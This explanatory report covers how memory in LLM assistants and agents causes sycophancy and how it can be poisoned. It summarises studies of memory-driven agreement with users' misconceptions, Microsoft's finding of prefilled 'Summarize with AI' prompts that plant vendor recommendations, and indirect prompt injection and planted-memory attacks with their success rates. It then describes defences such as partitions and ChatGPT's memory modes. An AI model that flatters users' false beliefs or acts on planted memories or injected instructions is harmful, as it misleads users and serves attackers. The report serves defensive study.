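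On the sycophancy cases, the median model failed 97.8% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro failed every case. The 17 health cases had the lowest average failure rate of any subject, 89%.

These figures do not show how often a deployed assistant gives sycophantic advice. Pulipaka and colleagues regard the sycophancy scenarios as close to real use, but they used a search procedure to select the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies failed. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and for showing that memory contributes to the failures, which became much less common when the researchers removed the memories.

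Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, ask a broader question, which is whether an agent can tell what role a memory should play. Three of their five tasks require the agent to hold a memory back:

- It must not treat a memory as factual evidence. A user's association of Australia with Sydney doesn't make Sydney the capital.
- It must respect a memory's scope. Someone who usually takes the cheapest transport may need a direct route when travelling with tired parents, one of whom has knee pain.
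- It must put evidence ahead of preference. A user's favourite AI model is the wrong choice for financial summaries if another one makes fewer numerical errors.

The other two tasks are choosing the current version of a preference that has changed and using a valid preference when the user wants a personal recommendation.

With no memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the factual questions correctly. With each of seven memory systems, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 63%, and its sycophancy rate rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%.

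Supplying the whole dialogue also worsened both models' results here, whereas it did little damage in MIST. One likely reason is that the full transcript protects the user only if someone in it objects to the misconception, and MIST's standard conversations include a correction. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the misconception instead, GPT-5.2's moral sycophancy with the full conversation rose from 6% to about 16%.

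Xiang and colleagues tested two simple prompts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with mixed or poor results. When the agent had the full dialogue, telling it to use preferences only where appropriate improved accuracy by 32 points on conflicts between memory and evidence. The same instruction reduced accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points in every setting tested, so a doctor who double-checks an answer this way could end up with a worse one.

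Sycophancy often comes with other kinds of excess personalisation. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions to test models for irrelevant personal references, repetition and undue agreement. Overall scores fell by 26 to 61% once a model had memory. The memory systems retrieved entries even for questions unrelated to the user, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length.

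### Real users, and models that did not change

The evidence discussed so far comes from invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

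A memory profile condensed from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. This agrees with the MIST result that a condensed memory can do more harm than the text it came from. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference.

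Two models did not follow the pattern. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profiles or the full conversations. Llama 4 Scout showed none with the profiles, but its rate rose by 25 points with the full conversations and by 15 points with unrelated synthetic conversations that contained nothing about any user. Much of the effect on that model may come from having more text in the prompt.

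The result for GPT-5.1 is good evidence that memory does not have to increase sycophancy, although a study with 38 participants could miss a small effect. It doesn't show that OpenAI's models are immune, since GPT-5.1 gave a sycophantic reply in 41% of cases before it received any context, and its successor, GPT-5.2, became much more sycophantic on MIST's moral questions. Results from one combination of model, memory system and prompt may not carry over to another, so an organisation would have to test its own.

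### When old entries get in the way of new ones

In principle, users who change their minds should be able to fix the problem by telling the assistant. In MIST, an explicit retraction removed most of the sycophancy, but it came in the same short conversation as the error. In a long history, a retraction may have less effect because the history also contains everything the user said before.

In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (August 2026) use the term "memory interference" for failures in which the relationships among stored entries change which entry determines the agent's decision. They tested this with travel-planning tasks in which a user's preference had changed and the agent should follow the new one. They kept the request and the updated entry the same and added up to eight other entries. The agent received only the three entries that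 the search ranked highest.

It followed the update in 84% of cases with nothing added. The table shows the rate after the researchers added eight entries of a single kind.

| Eight added entries | Search by matching words | Search by similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the preference | 82% | 66% |
| Repetitions of earlier history | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting values for the same preference | 34% | 40% |

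The content of the entries mattered more than their number. In another test, increasing the memory from three entries to 135 lowered the average rate only from 51% to 46%, though not steadily. This suggests that removing superseded entries would help more than capping the size of the store.

Older entries can keep an update out of the prompt, or the update can reach the prompt and still fail to guide the agent's decision. When the added entries conflicted, keyword search delivered the update to the agent in only 34% of cases, but the agent followed it in all of those. Search by meaning delivered it in 54% of cases, and the agent followed it in 74% of those.

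MemSyco-Bench contains a clear example of the second failure. The memory system A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, yet the model answered only 24% correctly. With Mem0, the model's accuracy was 53% when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both.

In the dietary example, suppose the user had mentioned the mistaken belief in eight conversations and withdrawn it in the ninth. The assistant might never retrieve the retraction, or might retrieve it alongside two confident statements of the old belief. Neither study tested this case, but the mechanism would be the same. Better search would solve only part of the problem. Ding and colleagues trained a selector on examples of interference, which raised correct answers on noisy updates by 11 to 61 points, mostly by getting the new entry into the prompt, but the competing entries were still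 included.

### Which questions should start without memory

The answer to whether smoking confounds a comparison of diets is the same for every user, so the question is well suited to a clean lane, meaning a session without memory of the user. The lane removes the user's stored misconception, any outdated versions of it and the instruction to personalise. A temporary chat with personalisation turned off is a similar commercial option. A clean lane does not help if the user repeats the misconception in the question.

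Other answers should depend on the asker. Someone with a penicillin allergy needs different advice about antibiotics, and a tenant's right to a returned deposit depends on the jurisdiction. PersistBench gives an idea of how much worse answers get in such cases when an assistant starts with almost no memory of the user. Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

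A less drastic filter, in which a second model chose the relevant memories, left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because the misconception is on the same topic as the question. A search should find an entry about smoking and diet when the question is about smoking and diet.

Selective memory therefore needs a different criterion. An assistant could read facts about the user but not the user's beliefs about the world. A penicillin allergy changes which answer is right, but a user's belief about smoking rates is not evidence of the actual rates. PersistBench tested an automatically optimised prompt that similarly tells the model never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. The prompt gave one of the better balances between limiting sycophancy and preserving useful recall, but it still relies on the model to comply. A store with set fields for allergies, current medicines and jurisdiction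 would keep general beliefs out of the prompt. Each field would need a date and a source, because people move and can be wrong about their own allergies.

In the dietary example, starting without memory loses nothing on the multiple-choice question, but it has drawbacks if the same user next asks for help planning the analysis of a new study. The assistant doesn't know the study population or which variables the team recorded. It also doesn't know that the user has seen little effect of smoking in earlier data. That could be true of those data even though it is wrong as a general rule, and a good adviser would ask to see the figures. The assistant also can't return to the objection that left the user unconvinced, because it has no record of the earlier disagreement.

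The user could paste in a description of the study. Alternatively, a fresh run could answer the general question about confounding, and a second run could receive that answer together with the details of the study. The second run might still shift the advice towards the user's view, so the user should see both answers. None of these studies tested this two-run arrangement.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by running this kind of comparison on its own replies. A medical service could do this for consequential questions, though each one would require a second run. It could send any disagreement to a clinician, who would judge whether the memory had made the answer better or worse.

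## Planted vendor recommendations and the design of partitioned memory stores

The mistaken belief about smoking and diet came from the user the assistant was advising, but some companies also try to plant beliefs in an assistant's memory. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning, a form of memory poisoning.

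Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses. They spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store.

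The researchers counted prompts that attempted to corrupt an assistant's memory, but did not measure how many succeeded or changed a decision. They note that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own Copilot. The sample came from email, so it can't be used to estimate how common the buttons are on the web.

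Microsoft illustrates the possible harm with a hypothetical finance chief who asks an assistant to research cloud vendors. The assistant strongly recommends the fictitious company Relecloud, and the firm commits millions to a multi-year contract. Weeks earlier, the finance chief had clicked a summary button on a blog post, and the assistant had stored a note that Relecloud was the best choice for such investments.

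### The Relecloud purchase under three designs

In the first design, the assistant keeps one store for all of the finance chief's work. As with the Northgate note, the search finds the entry about Relecloud because it resembles the new request, and the entry looks like the finance chief's own preference. Nothing in this design blocks the entry, so either the finance chief has to notice it in the list of saved memories or the model has to disregard it. If the whole company shares the store, the note can also affect other people's purchases.

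In a store partitioned by task, the purchase has its own partition, and the assistant reads only that partition when working on it. A click during an ordinary conversation would put the planted note in the general partition, so the assistant wouldn't read it when working on the purchase. But someone choosing a cloud vendor is likely to read vendors' blogs as part of that work, and a click then would put the note in the partition the assistant reads in later sessions. A separate partition for each session would prevent this, but the assistant would also lose access to its notes from last week's calls with the vendors.

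A vendor comparison isolated from shared memory starts with only the requirements and the bids, so a planted recommendation stays out of it no matter where the click that planted it happened. The recommendation remains in the assistant's ordinary memory, though, and someone still has to find and delete it.

Web pages can still mislead an assistant in a clean lane if it researches the vendors online. A page may contain hidden instructions that the model follows, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, considers retrieved outside content the route that developers most often miss. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 attacks that take effect within the same request. They succeeded 22.9% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 60% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these attacks relies on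 stored memory, so a clean lane would not have prevented them.

The lane confines the damage to one purchase, as long as it can't write to shared memory. The company could reduce the remaining risk by having a fresh run read each vendor's pages and fill in a form, as in the structured handoffs described earlier. The run that compares vendors would then never see the text of Relecloud's page, although a false price could still get through in the form.

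### Attacks that outlast the session

A planted entry has to pass three steps before it does harm:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

Published rates often cover only one or two of these steps, so they can look contradictory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested all three, using documents designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. One example was a marketing page that makes the assistant record that the user prefers a brand of drinks. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing 15 of the 200 memories meant to change an agent's actions.

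Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When all three steps were combined and a separate memory service stored the memories, the intended behaviour appeared in 41 to 74% of conversation tests. The researchers used an automated search to make their documents more effective, so these rates show what a determined attacker could achieve, and an ordinary summary button would probably succeed less often.

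Xu and colleagues tested how long a planted entry stays active. Their agents keep notes in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. The researchers planted an entry through outside content, withdrew, and then gave the agent the same related request in five new sessions. The table shows the results for the 36 attacks that relied on this file, as shares of all attempts.

| Model | Agent stored the entry | Acted on it in the first later session | Acted on it in the fifth |
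|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The rates do not steadily decline, because nothing removes the entry from the file and each session starts with the same text. Real users make more varied requests, many unrelated to the entry, so it would take effect less often.

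Xu and colleagues also tried written warnings. A general instruction to treat stored notes with caution made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 store far fewer planted entries, but it made Qwen3-235B more vulnerable, raising the success rate of attacks through the memory file from 53% to 72%. Labelling the file as untrusted also reduced the storage of planted entries but made little difference to those already there. Agents told they could edit or delete suspicious notes never did so in later sessions. Adding a warning therefore can't be relied on to neutralise entries already in memory.

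Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared three places where planted content can survive: conversation history, memory, and reusable skills (stored instructions for a type of task). They ran 1,896 cases on seven models. Planted instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases when the attack had to work immediately, but in 32.4% when the agent had stored them in memory and 39.2% when it had stored them as skills.

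False facts succeeded 56.1% of the time on average across the three places, compared with 32.9% for planted instructions. In one simulated case, a user asked an agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent tried to comply but deleted the wrong product because an attacker had supplied the stored product number. In the Relecloud story, a false contract term might be harder to catch than a note calling the company the best.

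Starting a new conversation gives little protection if memory stays on. Of the false facts that Qwen3.5-Plus had written to memory, 61% took effect at the first opportunity, and 94% had taken effect after a second, in a new session. Software that inspected incoming content and blocked unsafe writes to memory helped more, cutting the attack's average success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

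All of these tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models may resist better, but models of similar age differed widely, so it is risky to assume this without testing.

### Amazon's rules for writing and reading

AWS recommends controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. Each partition's name includes the user and session, which the software fills in at the time of the request. The agent's login separately limits which partitions it may open. If the agent requests the wrong one, by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page, the access system blocks the request. AWS also allows deliberately shared partitions, such as a product knowledge base that every support agent reads, as long as someone has decided which agents may use them.

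AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists four routes into memory: user messages, tool results, messages from other agents, and the consolidation that merges old entries. AWS recommends checking that each entry, whatever its route, has the right format, contains no prohibited or manipulative content, and fits the current task. Doubtful entries wait in a queue for a person to review.

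The Relecloud note would pass the format check and might pass the content check. The last check is more likely to catch it, because it is odd to store a view on which cloud provider to buy from when the request was to summarise a blog post. That check would be less useful if the finance chief had asked for the summary while working on the purchase.

AWS recommends protecting reads of sensitive records with the signature mentioned earlier. The software computes the signature from the record and a secret key when it stores the record, then checks it at every read. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* places this check at the fourth of five maturity levels, where the first is a single store shared by everyone.

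Signatures catch poisoning only when it tampers with stored records, although AWS presents them as a way to catch poisoning before it influences a decision. The Relecloud note enters through the normal write route, so the system signs it and the signature matches every time. A valid signature proves that an entry is unchanged since the system wrote it, not that it was true. Permission to write doesn't prove that an entry is true either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* treats this permission as separate from the entry's factual basis, which needs its own check before an agent acts on the entry.

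### Why filters miss plain false statements

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured how well content checks handle planted entries that contain no instructions. The test used Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company builds, and 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists for a user who has 20. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

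Aegis screens every write. Its filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false entries. Karunanidhi argues that a better text filter would not solve this, since detecting that 15 playlists is wrong requires data on how many the user has.

The prompts that Microsoft found should be easier to detect because they contain an instruction to remember something. But users also have good reasons to ask assistants to remember suppliers, so a filter that blocked all such requests would block ordinary use.

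Aegis has a second defence, which ranks entries partly by where they came from. Leaving out its smaller terms, the score of an entry is:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one if its similarity advantage exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the product's default weights (w_t = 0.15 for trust and w_s = 0.60 for similarity), that threshold is 0.175. The false entries had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions, so the default setting made no measurable difference.

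Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which moved the threshold to 0.544. Accuracy improved, but with a drawback that depended on which entries the system had labelled untrusted.

| Entries labelled untrusted | Correct without source ranking | Correct with the stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false ones and many harmless ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
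| The ones with the right answers, and no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70% figure is inflated because none of the harmless entries contained an answer, so excluding them also removed distractions. When the evidence came from untrusted sources, the stronger setting excluded all of it, and the assistant mostly replied that it didn't know. That is safer than a wrong answer but useless to someone who needs an answer. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved entries that may come from untrusted sources, but nobody has yet tested this on Aegis.

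Source ranking might not help against summary buttons, because the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, and Aegis trusts the user's own messages. The source label would be useful only if the software also recorded that the text came from a link.

### Checking a memory before using it

Some memory entries can be checked against a better source. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* described a design with separate procedures for storing, retrieving, rechecking and deleting memories. In its example, an engineering lead tells an assistant that the Atlas project is due on 15 December. The company later changes the date to 18 November in its planning system, but the assistant still gives the December date from memory.

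Under Microsoft's design, the assistant may remember how the lead likes summaries to look, because the lead is the authority on that. For the date, it asks a second agent that has access to the planning system, and the software deletes the outdated copy. If the planning system is unavailable, the assistant can show the stored date, with its source and time, only if company policy allows it. This check also catches honest errors, including the kind of attacker-free contamination that affected the clinical database agent.

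Rechecking would expose a false Relecloud price or an expired security certificate, because someone outside the conversation keeps the correct record. It can't test the statement that Relecloud is the best provider, since no database holds the answer. For a large purchase, a cautious rule would exclude any remembered claim that nobody can check. It would also exclude some honest judgements, such as a manager's view that a vendor's support team had been slow, unless the company could produce the support tickets.

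### Separate stores and owner labels

A partition can be physical or logical. Physical separation gives each client or project its own database and access credentials. Logical separation keeps all entries in one database, and software filters them by owner at every request. *AIM* (2026) describes a logical partition in which each record names its user and agent and carries a public or private label. Only the user who created a record can change it, even if everyone can read it.

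Logical separation can work: in the MemLeak experiments described earlier, a filter on owner labels blocked the leak just as a partitioned store did. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* turns this into a general rule, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

R(q, u, S) ⊆ {m in S : u is in scope(m)}

Whatever a user asks, the search may return only entries in the memory store that the user is permitted to read.

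Applying the filter on every route is difficult. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that holds many customers' data. The barrier between customers held. Within one customer's data, however, an agent that requested an entry directly by its identifier could read material reserved for another agent or team, because that route checked the customer but not the label restricting access within the customer's data. The operator fixed the fault during the study. Separate databases with separate credentials for each team would probably have prevented it, although an administrator can also give an agent the wrong credentials.

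Owner labels can also be too coarse. The finance chief may discuss a vendor alone with the assistant and later in a group that includes the vendor's representative, and memories from both conversations could have the same owner label. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, labels each memory with everyone who was present when the assistant recorded it. The memory enters a later prompt only if everyone in the current conversation is on that label. No forbidden fact reached a prompt in 79 synthetic scenarios, which the rule guarantees if the software applies it correctly.

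This rule protects confidentiality but not the accuracy of what the original audience receives. The Relecloud note would therefore stay out of the group conversation but still reach the finance chief. Liu accepts that the rule will sometimes withhold facts that everyone present already knows. Because one summary can combine facts from several audiences, Liu's system withholds certain combined summaries from everyone except the owner.

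*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that isolation must cover consolidation, publication, deletion and audit as well as storage and retrieval. A nightly job that condensed every client's entries into general lessons would mix information across partitions even if each search stayed within its own. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolated but Exposed* that a malicious outside tool could extract private memories even from an agent that kept each user's store separate.

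### What partitions cost

Few published figures exist for engineering overhead. Microsoft lists more complex software, larger logs and slower retrieval among the drawbacks of its memory controls, but doesn't quantify them. Margalit and colleagues tested auditability by tracing 50 entries back through four earlier versions or sources. They identified the right writer every time, and each step took less than a second. That delay matters little in an investigation, but it could be noticeable if an assistant traced every memory in every answer.

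Defences can also make an agent less capable. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on users' legitimate tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6% when it was told to be cautious about stored notes. Labelling the notes as untrusted did not reduce the score.

Updating duplicate data is usually a bigger problem than storing it. If 40 projects each keep a two-gigabyte copy of the supplier catalogue, the company stores 80 gigabytes, which is cheap. But when a warranty term changes, the company has to update all 40 copies, and any project that misses the update will give inconsistent advice. A shared read-only partition avoids this, although a false entry there would reach every project.

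Partitioning can improve retrieval. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) compared searching the whole store with searching only the correct partition on 3,767 queries, and reports that the partitioned search found more of the relevant memories however many entries the system was allowed to retrieve. A partition contains fewer entries that merely look relevant.

Isolation can also hide useful entries stored elsewhere. A colleague on another project may have recorded last year that Relecloud repeatedly missed its uptime commitments. A task partition or clean lane would exclude that warning along with the planted praise. The finance chief could ask the other project for its service records and attach them to the purchase, but only after learning that they exist.

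A company should weigh these costs against the work of removing a planted entry after it has spread. The *Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which agents built new skills from harmful old ones. Deleting only the original skills restored little of the lost performance, and also deleting everything derived from them restored more.

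Thorough deletion can also remove a lot of sound material. In work by Ameur and colleagues (2026), also described in the survey, deleting 1% of conversation turns and everything built on them erased 73% of derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but 3.8% when each summary covered only four turns. A company that expects to remove bad entries should therefore limit how much conversation each summary covers, in addition to keeping its partitions small.

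## ChatGPT's project-only memory, temporary chats and regulated workspaces

Most people who want to keep one piece of work separate from another can't design the memory store themselves, so they choose from a vendor's settings. ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, offers several kinds of chat that differ in whether they block reading from memory, writing to it, or both.

### How isolation followed memory

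ChatGPT's early memory feature kept notes that users could read and delete one by one. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, describes asking ChatGPT soon after this change to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. ChatGPT said it had added the sign partly because he had mentioned being there.

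In a second, more serious case, Willison was testing whether a model could work out where a photograph had been taken, then realised that ChatGPT could get the location from earlier chats, and had to start again. Someone who missed this might have concluded that the model could locate photographs when it had only retrieved the answer from memory.

Willison's main complaint was about control. According to Johann Rehberger's investigation, which Willison cites, ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it into every new one. Users could no longer check each item before it reached the prompt. Willison asked for memory that stayed within a project, which in ChatGPT is a group of chats with its own files and instructions. OpenAI released project-only memory that August, and in *ChatGPT release notes* Willison welcomed it as the feature he had requested in May.

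### What each mode reads and writes

The current rules are in several help pages, chiefly OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, *Projects in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In the table, "outside" means outside the chat or, for project-only memory, outside the project.

| Mode | What it reads from outside | What it writes to outside |
|---|---|---|
| Regular chat | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps, depending on plan and settings | Memories that later chats can use |
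| Project-only memory | No saved memories or outside conversations, though users can add files and connect apps | Nothing that outside chats can use |
| Personalised temporary chat | Existing memories, custom instructions and plugins | No memories while the chat remains temporary |
| Unpersonalised temporary chat | No memories, custom instructions or plugins | No memories while the chat remains temporary |
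| Locked chat | Relevant information from regular memory | Nothing from new messages to regular chats, but other locked chats can use them |

Only project-only memory and the unpersonalised temporary chat combine read isolation with write isolation. The names of the other modes can suggest more isolation than they provide. OpenAI introduced locked chats in October 2026 to hide sensitive conversations behind a PIN. New messages in a locked chat don't carry over into regular conversations, according to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026). But a locked chat still reads regular memory, so an old preference can shape its answers as easily as in an unlocked chat. A personalised temporary chat also reads memory, so it could still have added Half Moon Bay to the image.

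Of the five options, the unpersonalised temporary chat comes closest to isolation from shared memory. It suits questions like the one about smoking and diet, which have the same answer for every user. Temporary chats are personalised by default, so users have to select the unpersonalised option before their first message, and they can't change it once the conversation has started. The option is fairly new. The technology site Notebookcheck saw it on a free account in late August 2026.

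Projects also need checking because their default memory setting differs by plan. On most plans, including Business, ChatGPT can use outside conversations in a project with default memory, and can use that project's conversations in chats elsewhere. On Enterprise and Edu plans, default memory keeps conversations inside the project, but ChatGPT can still use the user's saved memories there.

Users can easily undo some of this isolation. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular chat, even if it began without personalisation, and ChatGPT may then use its content in later answers. Permanently unlocking a locked chat can make the whole conversation available to regular memory. Switching a project from project-only to default memory can make its chats available to the rest of the account. Locking a chat does not affect anything ChatGPT had already remembered.

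### What remains when memory is off

Turning off memory does not stop every use of earlier conversations. OpenAI still allows its safety systems to use limited context from them in rare, high-risk situations, including in unpersonalised temporary chats. A comparison of freezer bids is unlikely to trigger this, but these chats are not strictly guaranteed to be free of earlier context.

Users also can't easily confirm what shaped an answer. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email. OpenAI warns that this list may leave out factors that shaped the response, so an empty list does not prove that memory had no effect. Users can't see a list of what ChatGPT remembers in project memory.

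A user can get better evidence by asking the same question several times in a regular chat and several times in an unpersonalised temporary one. A consistent difference would suggest that something personal affected the answer, but it wouldn't show that memory was responsible, because the temporary chat also drops custom instructions and plugins.

Removing a memory takes more work than a user might expect from ChatGPT's menus. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete the source. To remove the fact fully, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat that produced it, then check for copies in the memory summary, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI lists archived chats among the places to check. In 2025, Willison found that archiving a silly conversation kept it from influencing later ones, but archiving no longer looks like a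 safe way to exclude a chat.

### Regulated workspaces and the health-privacy agreement

The US health-privacy law HIPAA restricts how hospitals and insurers use identifiable patient data, called protected health information (PHI). A hospital that gives this data to a software company generally needs a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract that requires the company to protect the data and limits what it may do with it.

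OpenAI offers such agreements with ChatGPT for Healthcare and with a version of ChatGPT Enterprise called Regulated Workspace. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026), these workspaces start with certain features turned off because those features don't support customers' HIPAA compliance.

Improved memory, which is off by default, continually updates a broad summary of the user's context, partly from past chats. The older system keeps a list of separate saved memories. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* places improved memory outside the business associate agreement and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it. An administrator can still enable it for chosen roles, such as staff who write training material and never handle patient records. The hospital then relies on those staff to keep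 patient data out of their chats.

The BAA covers a setting that OpenAI calls "Use shared memory" but does not cover improved memory. The switch for improved memory is nested under "Use shared memory", according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, so an administrator who has confirmed that the BAA covers the first setting could reasonably but wrongly assume that it also covers the second.

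OpenAI says explicitly that project-only memory does not change its guidance on the business associate agreement (BAA). Suppose a hospital enables improved memory, and a nurse creates a project-only project for discharge planning and pastes in a patient's record. Chats outside the project can't use the record, but the hospital has still entered PHI while using a feature that its BAA excludes. The project setting limits which chats can use the record, whereas the BAA governs what OpenAI must do with the data.

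The business associate agreement (BAA) covers shared projects, but one clinician's definition of "last year" could still carry over into a colleague's chat in the same project.

Locking a ChatGPT conversation with a PIN hides it from someone looking over the user's shoulder but gives it little legal protection. Locking does not add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation, according to the company's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT for Healthcare doesn't offer the feature. In ordinary Enterprise workspaces, authorised compliance officers can still get access to locked chats, which remain in the message logs that employers can obtain for compliance purposes, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

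### What users give up

The most obvious drawback of starting each task in an unpersonalised temporary chat is having to restate the same background every time. OpenAI's *Using projects in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends projects because they avoid this repetition. Users who leave a temporary chat without saving it also can't reopen it from their history the next day.

Project-only memory avoids much of the repetition within a project, but it excludes saved memories the user wants everywhere. In *Allow Project Isolation Without Disabling Saved Memory*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Mina_Blue asks for projects that can't read one another's conversations but can read memories the user deliberately saved. Mina_Blue describes moving chats in and out of project-only projects to limit leakage, and calls the work tiring and often impractical. A reply signed "Mark G." promised to log the idea as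 a feature request.

The request seems technically feasible, because default memory on Enterprise and Edu plans already comes close to it. Whether it is wise depends on what people save. A memory such as "uses a screen reader" is useful in every project, but "prefers Northgate" could distort the next purchase. Letting users approve particular memories for each project would handle both cases, though they would have another list to maintain.

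For now, a user can copy standing preferences into each project's instructions, but then has to update every copy when a preference changes. OpenAI has no setting that makes all projects project-only, so a user who forgets to change a new project's memory setting gets the default. Project-only memory also requires memory to be on for the whole account, so cautious users who have turned it off can't use the feature.

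Projects with project-only memory also can't use ChatGPT Work, a mode that can create documents and presentations, use connected apps and operate a browser. Ordinary chats in the project can still use many tools, but a team that depends on Work has to do that part of the job elsewhere and move some of the material out of the project.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google added comparable controls in 2025. When Anthropic launched memory for Claude that September, it gave each project a separate memory, so users didn't have to select isolation for every project as they do in ChatGPT. Claude's incognito chats stayed out of both the chat history and memory. Google introduced temporary chats for Gemini in August. It did not use them for personalisation or model training, and kept them for up to 72 hours, compared with up to 30 days for ChatGPT's. These were the terms at launch, and a company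 should check the current ones before relying on either product.

### Choosing a mode for a confidential acquisition

Suppose an analyst at an engineering company that uses ChatGPT Enterprise has six weeks to value a smaller competitor, Tarn Valves. Only eight people may know about the possible bid. The analyst worries that memory could carry an assumption from an earlier valuation, such as growth of 8% a year, into this one. The analyst also worries that ChatGPT could mention the bid during unrelated work, perhaps while a colleague is watching the screen as the analyst drafts a budget.

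A regular chat protects against neither risk. A locked chat would hide the conversation from the colleague and keep new messages about Tarn out of the budget chat, but it could still pick up the 8% assumption from regular memory. If the analyst forgets the PIN, resetting it deletes every locked chat, and OpenAI can't recover them.

An unpersonalised temporary chat addresses both worries for a single question, but over six weeks the analyst would have to upload Tarn's accounts and explain the deal repeatedly. A new project with project-only memory is a better fit, and OpenAI's *Projects* (2025) suggests the setting for "stealth project planning". The analyst should select it when creating the project, since a later change can need a few hours to take effect. If the analyst has already discussed Tarn in a regular chat, they should also check for a saved memory of it, because deleting the chat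 doesn't necessarily delete the memory.

The analyst still has to decide who may see the material. If the analyst shares the project with the deal team, every member can read its chats and download its files, and anyone with edit access can invite others. The analyst should invite the other seven by name and give them chat access only. The company's compliance tools can also access project data, so the people who run them may need to be on the list of those who know about the bid. Tarn's confidentiality agreement might forbid uploading its accounts to any outside service, regardless of memory settings. Law firms face a stricter version of this problem because they have to keep clients' information separate and prove that they did.

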